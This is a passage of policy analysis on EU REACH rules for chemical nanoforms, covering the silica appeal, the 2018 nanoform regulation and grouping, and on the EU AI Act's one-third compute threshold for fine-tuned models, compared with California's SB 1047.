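The companies pointed out that REACH requires information on "substances" and does not use the word "form". ECHA answered that companies must ensure their products are safe in every form they sell, that hazards can depend on form as well as composition, and that only the companies know which forms they make. Two environmental law groups, ClientEarth and the Center for International Environmental Law, joined the case and asked the Board to dismiss the appeal.

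On this point the Board agreed with ECHA. In a substance evaluation, ECHA may ask about individual forms even though REACH does not routinely require such information. But the agency must show that the substance may pose a risk, that the risk needs clarifying, and that the requested information could realistically lead to better protection.

### Why being a nanomaterial was not enough

The companies suspected that ECHA was concerned only because silica is a nanomaterial. They called the 100-nanometre limit a political choice, since for most materials there is no evidence of a turning point at any particular size. ECHA's replies were not entirely consistent. It suggested in some submissions that the general uncertainty about nanomaterials was reason enough to ask for more data. At the hearing it said it never relied on that uncertainty alone, although small size could add to a concern it had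 identified on other grounds.

In paragraph 105 of its decision, the ECHA Board of Appeal held that ECHA cannot establish even a potential concern merely by showing that a substance is a nanomaterial. The term classifies substances by size. Only some nanomaterials are hazardous, and their hazards do not necessarily differ from those of the same substance in bulk form. The Board added that no one had yet established a consistent causal link between size and hazard, and that materials below the legal size limit are not necessarily more dangerous than those above it.

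The Board rejected the general inference that a substance is hazardous because its particles are small. That does not contradict NIOSH's findings on titanium dioxide, which were much narrower and concerned two powders of one substance.

Paragraph 105 concerns only what ECHA has to show when it singles out a substance for extra demands. It does not prevent legislators from requiring data on every nanomaterial as a precaution, just as REACH requires data on every substance above one tonne, whether or not anyone suspects it of being dangerous.

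The Board treated coatings the same way. An EU scientific committee had advised that each combination of a nanomaterial and a coating needs its own safety evaluation. The Board found this advice too general to show a concern about coated silica. ECHA had also complained that the companies had supplied no data showing that coated and uncoated silica were equally toxic, but the Board replied that missing information is not itself evidence of a risk.

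### The rat study

The companies still lost their argument that ECHA had relied on size alone, because ECHA also had evidence from rats. In 1987 Reuzel and colleagues exposed rats to three commercial silica products for 13 weeks and then observed them for up to a year. At 30 milligrams per cubic metre of air, the pyrogenic silica caused the most severe lung changes, and the rats only partly recovered. A surface-treated pyrogenic silica caused similar but generally less severe changes that almost completely disappeared. The precipitated silica caused mild changes that healed quickly.

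The researchers also concluded that any safe level of the pyrogenic silica would be below 1 milligram, the lowest concentration they tested. According to ECHA, the silica caused fibrosis, or scarring, at that concentration. All three products were nanomaterials, so that category could not explain why one did so much more harm than another.

The companies attributed the scarring to overload, meaning that the rats had breathed in more dust than their lungs could clear, whatever the dust was made of. ECHA had a good answer. At about 30 milligrams, the lungs of rats exposed to pyrogenic silica contained less silicon than those of the other rats, so the precipitated silica should have done more damage if quantity were the cause. (ECHA's own account was a little untidy. One passage of its decision reports no scarring from precipitated silica at 30 milligrams, while another mentions a single finding.)

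The companies also cited a study of workers at five German silica plants that found negligible effects on health. The Board gave it little weight because the study did not relate dose to effect or make clear what the workers had inhaled and for how long. A new review of tissue slides from the 1987 study also failed to persuade the Board, which regarded it as another expert opinion on the same evidence.

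The Board found one old study of one pyrogenic product sufficient, though this is fairly thin evidence. It reasoned that ECHA may need less evidence of hazard when exposure is high, and companies were producing more than a million tonnes of silica a year.

### Why most of the demands failed

The study showed a potential concern only for untreated pyrogenic silica. ECHA argued that the unexplained differences between the types justified investigating all of them. The Board accepted that this could be a legitimate aim, but found that ECHA had not explained how measuring every form would reveal what made some silica more toxic. It therefore annulled the demands concerning precipitated silica, silica gel and colloidal silica.

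The Board also annulled both demands on surface-treated silica, which is harder to justify. The treated silica had caused roughly similar changes in the rats' lungs, though milder and almost fully reversible. The Board considered this too little to justify further testing, but one of the two demands required no new tests. ECHA had only asked the companies for their existing toxicity data and an explanation of whether data on untreated silica could stand in for data on treated silica.

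That left pyrogenic silica, whose forms ECHA had defined as "all individual size grades and trade names" that companies could tell apart by "differences in characteristics". The companies estimated that the four types of silica had between 101 and 101,000 forms, depending on how one read this definition, and ECHA did not dispute the figures. With seven properties for each form, that is between about 700 and 700,000 results. ECHA would have let companies group similar forms, but the Board thought that even then they would have to produce a large amount of data with no certainty about its use. It called the demand premature and disproportionate, since the data would be wasted if new tests showed that pyrogenic silica was harmless.

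The Board rejected the demand for the uses of each form because it lacked legal certainty, the same ground on which the demands on sodium aluminium silicate had failed. The definition did not indicate which differences separated one form from another, or how large they had to be. The Board also found the demand premature. ECHA had argued that it would need to know the uses to design proportionate restrictions, and that asking later would mean another round of evaluation. Its concern about delay was fair, since the Netherlands' evaluation had been on the EU's programme since February 2012 and the new deadline for the rat study was 9 July 2019.

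### The test that survived

The rat study avoided the problem of defining a form because ECHA had specified which pyrogenic silicas to test. The agency asked for those with the lowest and highest surface area and, at each extreme, those with the fewest and the most hydroxyl groups. Testing these four combinations would help show whether either property affected toxicity.

The companies objected that surface area and hydroxyl groups rise together, so two of the four combinations would duplicate the others. The Board could not tell who was right, but it allowed the companies to test just two samples if they could justify doing so. Testing two would be cheaper, but it could not show which property caused any difference in harm.

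A science consortium set up by the animal-rights organisation PETA supported the companies. It argued that a five-day study would be enough and that ECHA should have collected the physical data before requiring any animal tests. REACH allows tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. The Board replied that a five-day study could not show whether damage from repeated exposure was reversible, and that no alternative to animal testing existed for this purpose.

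The Board kept the animal study and annulled the demand for physical data, the opposite of what the consortium wanted. The companies would still need some of that data to identify which of their silicas had the highest and lowest surface area.

### What ECHA could no longer demand

After these rulings, ECHA could not use a compliance check to make a company list the nanoforms of a registered substance, or describe their sizes and coatings, as part of the substance's identity. It could still demand toxicity data for everything the registration covered. It could also ask about particular forms in a substance evaluation if it had specific evidence of a potential risk, specified the forms and explained how the answers would help.

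A substance evaluation is a reasonable way to investigate a form already under suspicion, but a poor way to find out which forms are on the market, because ECHA needs evidence of a possible risk before it can request information. ECHA needed new legislation to get that information routinely from every company, and the EU amended REACH in 2018. ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* (2023) applies to a named set of similar nanoforms of titanium dioxide.

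## The EU's 2018 rules on nanoforms

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* amended REACH to require the identity information on nanoforms that the Board of Appeal had said ECHA could not demand. Since 1 January 2020, companies have had to provide separate information on each nanoform covered by a registration.

The regulation did not turn nanoforms into new substances. A company that makes both coarse and nanoscale titanium dioxide keeps a single registration number, as ECHA's *Webinar on revised REACH annexes for nanomaterials* (2019) confirms. Coating the particles does not create a new substance either. But the company must now describe each nanoform, report its manufacture and use, and explain why the safety data in the registration are adequate for it. If the data are inadequate, the company must fill the gap, with new tests if necessary. EPA's 2017 rule required no new tests.

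### The 50% threshold

A particle counts towards the 50% by number that makes a powder a nanoform if any of its external dimensions is between 1 and 100 nanometres. A plate 20 nanometres thick and 5,000 nanometres wide therefore counts. Particles that have clumped or fused together still count individually. The definition also includes graphene flakes, single-walled carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms) with a dimension below 1 nanometre.

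Unlike EPA's rule, the EU definition applies whether or not the company wanted small particles, so it also covers pigments that have always contained them.

Counting particles gives a very different result from weighing them. In a powder with equal numbers of 50-nanometre and 500-nanometre spheres, each large sphere weighs as much as 1,000 small ones, so the small spheres make up about 0.1% of the mass. The powder is a nanoform under the EU definition. It would not be one if the threshold were 50% by mass, and EPA's 1% weight limit would exempt it.

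The table compares this powder with three others, all made of titanium dioxide spheres.

| Powder | Nanoscale share by number | Nanoscale share by mass | Surface per gram | EU nanoform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of 50 nm and 500 nm | 50% | 0.1% | 2.9 m² | Yes |
| Equal masses of 50 nm and 500 nm | 99.9% | 50% | 15.7 m² | Yes |
| All 500 nm | 0% | 0% | 2.9 m² | No |
| All 105 nm | 0% | 0% | 13.6 m² | No |

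The first powder has almost the same surface area per gram as the pure 500-nanometre powder, yet only the first is a nanoform. The 105-nanometre powder has nearly five times as much surface area per gram but is not a nanoform. If surface area is what matters, as it was for lung tumours in rats, the EU definition classifies these powders badly. A threshold of 50% by mass would correctly exclude the first powder, but it would also exclude the 105-nanometre one.

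Counting particles makes sense because a tiny mass can contain a great many of them. A kilogram of the first powder contains only about a gram of small spheres, but that gram contains roughly 3.6 million billion particles. The European Commission argued in an earlier paper that nanoparticles can pass through membranes and into cells where larger particles cannot. A regulator concerned about this would want to know about the gram of small spheres, even though it barely changes the powder's total surface area.

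### Staying just below the line

Suppose 51% of the particles in a similar mixture are 50-nanometre spheres and the rest are 500-nanometre spheres. Adding 42 grams of the 500-nanometre powder to each kilogram of the mixture would bring the share of nanoscale particles just below 50% without removing any of them.

This would probably not help a manufacturer in the EU. When a company asked about a mixture that was 10% nanomaterial, ECHA replied that whoever manufactures or imports a nanoform must register it even if they later mix it with other substances. The same reasoning should apply to a nanoform that a manufacturer dilutes with a coarse powder of the same substance. An importer might have more success if the powder is blended abroad, because an importer's duties depend on the form it brings into the EU.

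A manufacturer could also adjust its process to avoid the duties specific to nanoforms. If the particles are all larger than 1 nanometre, a powder meets the 50% test when its median particle size is 100 nanometres or less. Raising the median of a fairly uniform powder from 98 to 102 nanometres would remove all of those duties but cut the surface area per gram by only about 4%. The definition does not forbid this. ECHA's *Appendix for nanoforms applicable to the Guidance on Registration and Substance Identification* (2022) advises companies whose powders fall below 50% to keep their size measurements in case inspectors ask for them.

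Those measurements are uncertain near the 50% threshold. If a laboratory counts 500 particles from a powder that is really 51% nanoscale, the result will fall below 50% by chance nearly one time in three. With 10,000 particles, that happens about one time in 45. A company could count several small samples and keep the result it prefers.

### What distinguishes one nanoform from another

A substance can have many nanoforms. The regulation distinguishes them by four groups of characteristics, which ECHA's guidance explains in detail.

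| Characteristic | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Size distribution | The sizes below which 10%, 50% and 90% of the particles fall, and the share between 1 and 100 nm |
| Surface treatment | Each coating agent, the amount used, the process and the resulting surface chemistry |
| Shape and crystallinity | The shape, the ratio of length to width for long or flat particles, and the crystal structure |
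| Surface area | The area per gram or per cubic centimetre |

Any difference beyond normal variation between batches makes a product a different nanoform. If a company deliberately changes its process, for example by using another solvent or temperature, ECHA treats the product as a different nanoform even when the measurements are almost identical. The only exception is a change meant to make batches more consistent.

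This threshold is far lower than EPA's seven standard deviations. It is also harder to avoid through a series of small changes, because each deliberate change creates another nanoform, no matter which earlier product the company uses for comparison.

Many of these differences, however, do not affect safety. A manufacturer with 30 grades of a pigment could have 30 nanoforms, each needing its own description and evidence. The Commission therefore allowed companies to group them.

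### Sets of similar nanoforms

A set of similar nanoforms is a group that a company may describe and assess together. The company must state the limits of the set for all four groups of characteristics. It must also show that variation within those limits does not affect the assessment of hazard, exposure or risk. A nanoform can belong to only one set.

Neither the regulation nor the guidance defines "similar" numerically. ECHA explains that the right limits depend on the material. If researchers know that a substance's effects change at a particular size, the company must put nanoforms above and below that size in separate sets. Likewise, if fibres longer than 15 micrometres are known to pose a different hazard, longer and shorter ones belong in different sets. Where hazard changes gradually with size, one set may be enough if the company chooses its test sample cautiously enough.

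ECHA also starts from the position that some forms do not belong together:

- amorphous and crystalline forms
- different crystal structures, such as anatase and rutile titanium dioxide
- coated and uncoated particles
- particles in different shape categories, such as roughly spherical and elongated ones

A company can sometimes overcome these presumptions with evidence. For instance, two crystal structures may share a set if both dissolve readily in the body and the environment. Particles with different coatings may share a set if the coating agents are chemically similar, leave similar surfaces, cover about the same proportion of the particle, and do not change the particle's toxicity or how it moves through the body.

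A company that wants to assess several nanoforms together has to prove that they are similar. When a participant in ECHA's 2019 webinar asked for evidence that different nanoforms have different hazards, ECHA answered only that they may, and that companies must justify assessing several together. ECHA does not have to show a specific concern first, although it had to in the silica case.

The burden can be awkward, though, because a company may need toxicity data on several nanoforms to justify testing only one. Testing the extremes of a proposed set, as ECHA did with pyrogenic silica, is a sensible compromise if hazard changes steadily between them, but it works less well if a nanoform in the middle behaves differently from both extremes.

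### Reusing data between forms

If a company cannot put two nanoforms in one set, it must report them separately, but it may still be able to use a test on one as evidence about the other. Chemicals regulators call this read-across. A set needs a single justification that holds for every kind of safety information, whereas read-across can rest on a different argument for each test.

Companies normally justify read-across, the use of data on one substance to assess another, by pointing to similar molecular structures, which often lead to similar effects. This argument fails for nanoforms of one substance because it would justify every transfer of data between particle sizes, even where toxicity tests show different effects. The European Commission therefore specified that "molecular structural similarities alone cannot serve as a justification" for grouping nanoforms.

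A company has to explain how size, shape, surface and solubility affect the result it wants to reuse. If a nanoform dissolves quickly in the body, for example, its toxicity may come mainly from the dissolved substance, and data on the coarse form may be a good guide. That argument is harder to make for particles that persist. Silica is the clearest example of how data on one form can mislead about another, since pyrogenic and precipitated silica had quite different effects on rats' lungs. The evidence for such differences is weaker for zinc oxide. According to JD Supra, a German evaluation found that its registered nanoforms differed in surface properties and solubility but only slightly in toxicity.

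The regulation also changed some testing requirements. For ordinary chemicals, a company can skip certain tests on aquatic organisms if the substance is highly insoluble in water, because the organisms are unlikely to absorb much of it. Insolubility alone no longer justifies skipping those tests for nanoforms. At the lowest tonnage, companies normally test acute toxicity by mouth, but they must test nanoforms by inhalation unless people are unlikely to breathe them in. They must also measure how readily a nanoform gives off dust, unless exposure to it in granular form can be ruled out.

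### When a customer creates the nanoform

A company that buys a registered substance in the EU and mills it into a nanoform does not have to register the result. Under REACH, the company is a downstream user, as is a company that buys a nanoform and coats it.

The downstream user must first check whether the supplier's registration covers the new nanoform. If it doesn't, the user can tell the supplier what it makes and how it is used, and ask the supplier to add it. If the supplier refuses, or the user wants to keep its process secret, the user must write its own chemical safety report showing that the nanoform can be used safely. There are exemptions, including for small quantities and for research, and a user relying on either of those has to tell ECHA. BAuA's *Obligations of a downstream user in the context of nanoforms of a substance* notes that the duties range from a risk assessment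 to a full safety report, depending on the circumstances. (BAuA is Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.)

German authorities consider this a gap because information about the new nanoform may never reach the regulator. In 2022 BAuA proposed adding Article 38a to REACH. It would require a downstream user that produces at least one tonne of nanoforms a year to send ECHA a description of each one, the quantity, information on safe use and a chemical safety report.

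Pigment manufacturers oppose this. Their German association, VdMi (2024), argues that the wording would also catch companies that merely mix or disperse a registered nanoform, since each would have to check whether it had made a new one. It cites a study estimating that Belgium alone had between 800,000 and 1.3 million finished articles containing nanoforms. Eurocolour and VdMi (2025) add that breaking coarse particles into nanoscale ones takes far more energy than ordinary processing. (Eurocolour is the European association for makers of pigments, dyes and fillers.)

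The objection to the wording is sound, because ECHA treats almost any deliberate change as creating a new nanoform, and a paint maker could struggle to prove that it had not made one. But the argument about energy applies only to particle size, and a company can also create a new nanoform by coating particles without breaking them. Limiting Article 38a to companies that deliberately mill or coat a substance would meet much of industry's objection and still fill most of the gap.

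### Registrations since 2020

Companies were slow to comply. By 24 February 2020, nearly two months after the deadline, ECHA had received 95 submissions covering 36 substances, according to a notice that Chemycal (2020) republished. ECHA had expected about 300 substances, based on the Belgian and French national inventories and a catalogue of nanomaterials in cosmetics. Half of the submissions failed the completeness check, in which ECHA looks for missing information before it accepts a registration.

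The number of dossiers then rose steadily. By 1 March 2021, ECHA (2021) had accepted 247 dossiers for 81 substances. It had issued final rejections for only six incomplete updates, five of which later succeeded. The total reached 478 dossiers by October 2021 (ECHA, *Tour de table*, 2021) and 713 by September 2022 (ECHA, *Tour de table*, 2022). VdMi, citing ECHA, gives 939 dossiers for 176 substances in late 2024.

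That is a little under 60% of the 300 substances expected, but the estimate is doubtful. The Nanotechnology Industries Association (2020) reports that ECHA had lowered the estimate from 375, and that Eurocolour believed 30% of the pigments, dyes and fillers on the EU's public list of nanomaterials did not belong there. Some of the apparent shortfall may therefore be substances that nobody sells as nanoforms. Companies that have not measured their powders may also account for some of it, as may downstream users, who do not register.

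A complete dossier can still contain poor data. ECHA planned to start with multi-walled carbon nanotubes and titanium dioxide, checking the descriptions of the nanoforms before the safety data. Experts discussed the first draft decisions in October 2022 (ECHA, 2022). In April 2023 ECHA ordered companies to supply missing information on a set of titanium dioxide nanoforms. It used the same kind of check as for its earlier request, which the Board had annulled.

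Germany's review of the first five years found that many dossiers still lacked required data, including on the identity and properties of the nanoforms, according to the Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025). The authorities also complained that some test methods did not yet exist for nanoforms and that ECHA had examined only a few dossiers. Eurocolour and VdMi reply that the dossiers are complete and prove the nanoforms safe. Because so few dossiers have been examined, it is hard to support that claim or to know how common the failures are.

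### The definition and the law in 2026

The EU definition of a nanoform comes from a general definition of nanomaterials that the Commission recommended in 2011. The Commission revised the recommendation in 2022 but kept the 50% threshold. The new version replaces the special mention of carbon materials with a rule for all very thin rods, tubes and plates (European Commission, 2022). It also lets laboratories leave out particles with at least two dimensions above 100 micrometres, because they are difficult to measure alongside tiny ones.

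The 2022 revision of the recommendation did not automatically change REACH, which has its own definition. A tube 0.8 nanometres wide and 500 nanometres long counts under the revised recommendation whatever it is made of. Neither dimension is between 1 and 100 nanometres, so under REACH the tube counts only if it is a single-walled carbon nanotube.

The 2018 regulation remains in force. The OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 the Commission was planning to propose a wider revision of REACH that December. The revision would update the definition of a nanomaterial and address problems with sets of nanoforms and downstream users. ECHA was also working on enforceable criteria for when nanomaterials are the same or can be grouped, and had reviewed more than 1,000 papers, drafted a decision tree and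 begun testing it on case studies. The European Parliament had rejected an attempt to align the definition in food law, so the same powder can still be a nanomaterial under one EU law and not another.

### Simpler grouping or lower tonnage thresholds

Industry and the German authorities agree that companies find sets too complicated. According to an early ECHA summary, about three-quarters of the dossiers reporting nanoforms covered single nanoforms rather than sets, although some companies may have had only one nanoform to report.

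Eurocolour and VdMi want a simpler grouping system. Many pigments and fillers have been on sale for decades or longer, and manufacturers have developed numerous grades with slightly different technical properties. The associations argue that if each grade needed its own studies, companies would have to kill thousands more animals and would learn very little. They also want regulators to accept old studies that nobody labelled as nanomaterial studies at the time, because if a company can show that its product has not changed, an old test on that product was a test on the nanoform.

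This is persuasive where the records exist. ECHA itself relied on the 1987 rat study of silica nearly 30 years later. But the associations tend to assume that grades with different sizes and surfaces have comparable toxicity, which a company ought to demonstrate. VdMi goes further, claiming that particle size has no significant influence on the risk assessment of pigments and fillers. That is hard to reconcile with NIOSH's findings on titanium dioxide, which is a pigment.

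The argument for lower tonnage thresholds is based on the exemption from registration for companies that make less than a tonne of a substance a year. A large producer of titanium dioxide must report even a nanoform that it makes in tiny amounts, and the data requirements depend on its total tonnage. A specialist company that makes far more of the same nanoform, but less than a tonne a year in total, is exempt.

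Weight is a poor guide to how much nanomaterial people may encounter. At 25 nanometres, 100 kilograms of titanium dioxide has as much surface area as a tonne at 250 nanometres, and 100 times as many particles. A one-tonne threshold at 250 nanometres would therefore become 100 kilograms at 25 nanometres if it were based on surface area. Nanoscale substances also tend to be produced in low volumes, which is why EPA's reporting rule has no minimum.

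The Commission kept the tonnage thresholds but tightened the rules for small volumes. For volumes between 1 and 10 tonnes, companies can often omit some toxicity data if nothing suggests that the substance is hazardous. They can no longer do so for an insoluble nanoform with widespread uses, such as in consumer products. The Commission used insolubility as a proxy for possible harm because existing methods could not predict which nanoforms were dangerous.

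Lower thresholds would burden small manufacturers most, since they would spread the cost of testing over fewer sales. Grouping could reduce that cost by letting them rely on existing studies of similar nanoforms. A reasonable compromise would be to require a basic description of each nanoform at a much lower tonnage, and new animal studies only when the company cannot justify using existing data.

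## The EU's one-third compute rule for fine-tuned models

Under the EU AI Act, a company can fine-tune a general-purpose AI model into a new one, but the Act does not specify how large the change has to be. In July 2025, the European Commission set a threshold based on a ratio of training compute, high enough that it expected few modifications to cross it. By contrast, under EU chemicals law, almost any deliberate change to a nanoform creates another nanoform.

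### When a modifier becomes a provider

A downstream modifier is someone other than the original provider who changes a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), modifiers count as the provider of the resulting model only if they make "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative criterion is that the modification used training compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

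The European Commission's guidelines treat compute only as evidence of a significant change, and the Commission says it will assess each case individually, though summaries often present the one-third ratio as the whole test. The Commission could therefore argue that a modifier that used far less than a third of the original compute had become a provider because the fine-tuning made the model much more dangerous. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's *General FAQ*, which says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier that had relied on the FAQ would have a fair complaint. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

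Sometimes the modifier has no reasonable way to know or estimate how much compute went into the original model. The Commission then substitutes a third of one of two fixed thresholds:

- For a model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Systemic risk is the Act's category for the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in it.
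- For any other general-purpose model, the line is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission normally treats a model above 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

Under recital 109, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can avoid the documentation and the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary.

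The same one-third threshold applies to models with systemic risk, but crossing it has heavier consequences. The Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The open-source exemptions do not apply.

The rule covers changes by other companies but not the original provider's own updates. Many customers fine-tune a model through the original provider's online service and never hold the weights, so it isn't always clear which company made the change. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control of the weights an important factor.

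### Why a third of the original compute

The Commission chose compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It expects a modification above the threshold to change a model enough to matter to regulators and to companies that build on it. It also expects the modification to involve enough new data to justify a copyright policy and a public summary. For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would alter the risk.

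These are reasons to have some threshold, but the Commission gives no evidence for setting it at a third rather than a tenth or a half.

It does explain why the threshold is relative. Training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. People who modify large models would therefore reach a fixed threshold sooner than people who make the same kind of change to small ones.

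Training takes an estimated six operations per parameter per token. If the original developer trained a model with P parameters on D tokens, the original compute is about 6PD. Fine-tuning all the parameters on d tokens takes about 6Pd. The ratio is d/D regardless of the model's size, so the modifier exceeds the one-third threshold by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

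The one-third rule treats large and small models equally, as the Commission intended, but it allows more modification of models that were trained on more data. Suppose two models each have 8 billion parameters, the first trained on 1.5 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion. A modifier could train the first on up to 0.5 trillion more tokens, and the second on up to 5 trillion more, without becoming a provider. The Commission does not explain why the second model should get ten times the allowance.

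The reasoning also fits reinforcement learning poorly. There, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour successful attempts. Much of the compute can go into generating attempts rather than processing new data, so a modifier might exceed the one-third threshold with little outside data to put in a public summary.

It is also unclear how much of that compute counts. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. For models with systemic risk, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that the developer later discards. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning resemble synthetic data, so the compute behind them probably counts for models with systemic risk but may not count for other models.

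### An 8-billion-parameter example

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of this original training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

A company then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 novels. This takes about 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the threshold is 500,000 times higher. The company would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Few companies have that much text, and one that did might prefer to train its own model.

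If the company could not know or estimate the original compute, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 700 billion tokens. The fine-tune would still be below it by a factor of about 70,000.

### The April 2025 draft

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had first proposed fixed thresholds. In the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a modifier would have taken on the ordinary duties of a provider after using about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, whatever the original had taken. This was a third of 10²² FLOP, the level at which the AI Office then proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose. (The law firm Orrick describes the draft differently. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the threshold was already a third of the original model's compute.)

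For the 8-billion-parameter model, the draft threshold corresponds to about 63 billion tokens of fine-tuning, one-eightieth of what the final rule allows. For a model with 400 billion parameters, it is only 1.25 billion tokens. The Commission's argument for a relative threshold is strongest here, because the draft would have allowed modifiers of the larger model only a fiftieth as much data as modifiers of the smaller one.

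The draft also had two tests for systemic risk. If the original model had systemic risk, a modifier would have taken on the additional duties after using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it did not, the modifier would have taken them on once the original training and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, provided the modifier could reasonably know how much compute the original training used.

The Commission's final rules for modifiers dropped the draft's test based on total compute from the original training and the modification combined, which creates a gap. Suppose the original training took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, enough to trigger the Act's presumption of systemic risk, but the modifier has used only 22% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold. Under the draft, the modifier would have had to assess the model's systemic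 risks. Under the final criterion, it does not become a provider, and the original provider had no duty to assess those risks because its own model was below 10²⁵. The Commission could still try to show that the modification had significantly changed the systemic risk, but the amount of compute would no longer support its case.

The draft was also clearer about the duties. It would have required a modifier of a model with systemic risk to assess the whole modified model anew. The final guidelines limit the documentation and copyright duties to the modification but don't specify whether the risk assessment is limited in the same way. It probably can't be, because the risk comes from the new training and the original abilities together.

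In April 2025, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification had yet changed systemic risk significantly. That assumption is doubtful because, in experiments, cheap fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards.

### California's fixed threshold

California's legislature chose a fixed threshold in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. As in the AI Office's draft, the compute threshold for a modification was about a third of the threshold for an original model.

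The table compares how much compute a modifier could use before the main threshold applied. For the three larger models, the EU draft column gives the threshold for systemic-risk duties.

| Original training (FLOP) | Final EU guidelines | EU draft | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²¹ | No threshold, as the original is not covered |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | No threshold, as the original is not covered |
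| 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |

The final EU threshold rises with the amount of compute used to train the original model. If a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ to train, it does not meet the criterion, because it has used only a sixth of the original compute rather than a third. A model trained from scratch with the same 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be at five times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. SB 1047 would have covered the modification if it cost enough money.

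A fixed compute threshold has the opposite problem, because it catches more modifiers as compute becomes cheaper. SB 1047's $10 million cost condition would have limited this. The Commission's guidelines include a calculation that assumes an Nvidia H100 processor has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, the bill's compute threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations takes about 17 million processor-hours. This would cost about $34 million at $2 an hour, so a modifier at the threshold would also meet the cost condition. If the price fell below about 60 cents an hour, the cost would be under $10 million and the bill would no longer treat the result as a new covered model.

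Neither approach covers a small fine-tune that makes a model dangerous. Newsom made a related objection in his veto message, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

### Several modifiers below the line

If three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, together they add 90%, but none of them exceeds the one-third threshold.

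They might be able to go further, because the Commission does not explain what counts as the "original model" in such a chain. If each company may compare its work with the model it received, the allowance grows at every step. Three companies that each add just under a third of the compute behind the model they received could bring the total to about 2.4 times the original compute. Companies could use the same stepwise approach to stay below EPA's size threshold for nanoscale materials.

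One company could also divide its work into stages. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines do not specify whether successive changes by the same modifier add up. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, because the Act emphasises responsibility over a model's whole life and counts training compute cumulatively. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise avoid the rule by pausing between training runs, which the Commission would be unlikely to accept. Successive changes by separate companies are harder to deal with, because a later modifier may not know what earlier ones did.

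Companies could have avoided SB 1047's threshold with the same kind of splitting. Four companies could each have used 2 × 10²⁵ operations without any of them becoming the developer of a new covered model. But the original developer would still have been responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent modified versions below the threshold from causing critical harm. That would have been a heavy burden for developers of open-weight models, who cannot control what other people do with their models.

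### Merged models

Developers can also combine models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. Suppose two companies separately fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model, each using 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, two-thirds of the amount that would make it a provider. A third company then averages the two sets of weights. The fine-tuning behind the merged model took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in total, well above the threshold of 2.4 × 10²³, but the third company itself performed only a few billion operations.

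The Commission's guidelines count the compute that went into all the combined weights toward a merged model's cumulative training compute, so a company cannot keep a model below 10²⁵ FLOP by building it from separately trained parts. But the one-third criterion concerns the compute "used for the modification", and the guidelines do not make clear whether this includes compute that somebody else spent on the weights being merged. If it does, the third company is a provider; otherwise, no amount of merging could make anyone a provider under the criterion.

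Counting the inherited compute fits the Commission's purpose better, since a merged model can differ greatly from either of the models it combines. It would also put duties on hobbyists who merge models on a home computer and may not know how those models were trained. Merging would not have counted as fine-tuning under SB 1047, which defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to more data.

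### When the original compute is undisclosed

The fallback thresholds are usually much lower than a third of the original model's actual training compute. If a model with systemic risk took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this figure can use 10²⁶ FLOP before meeting the criterion. A modifier that can neither know nor estimate it can use only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth as much. A developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore lowers the threshold for customers who cannot estimate it.

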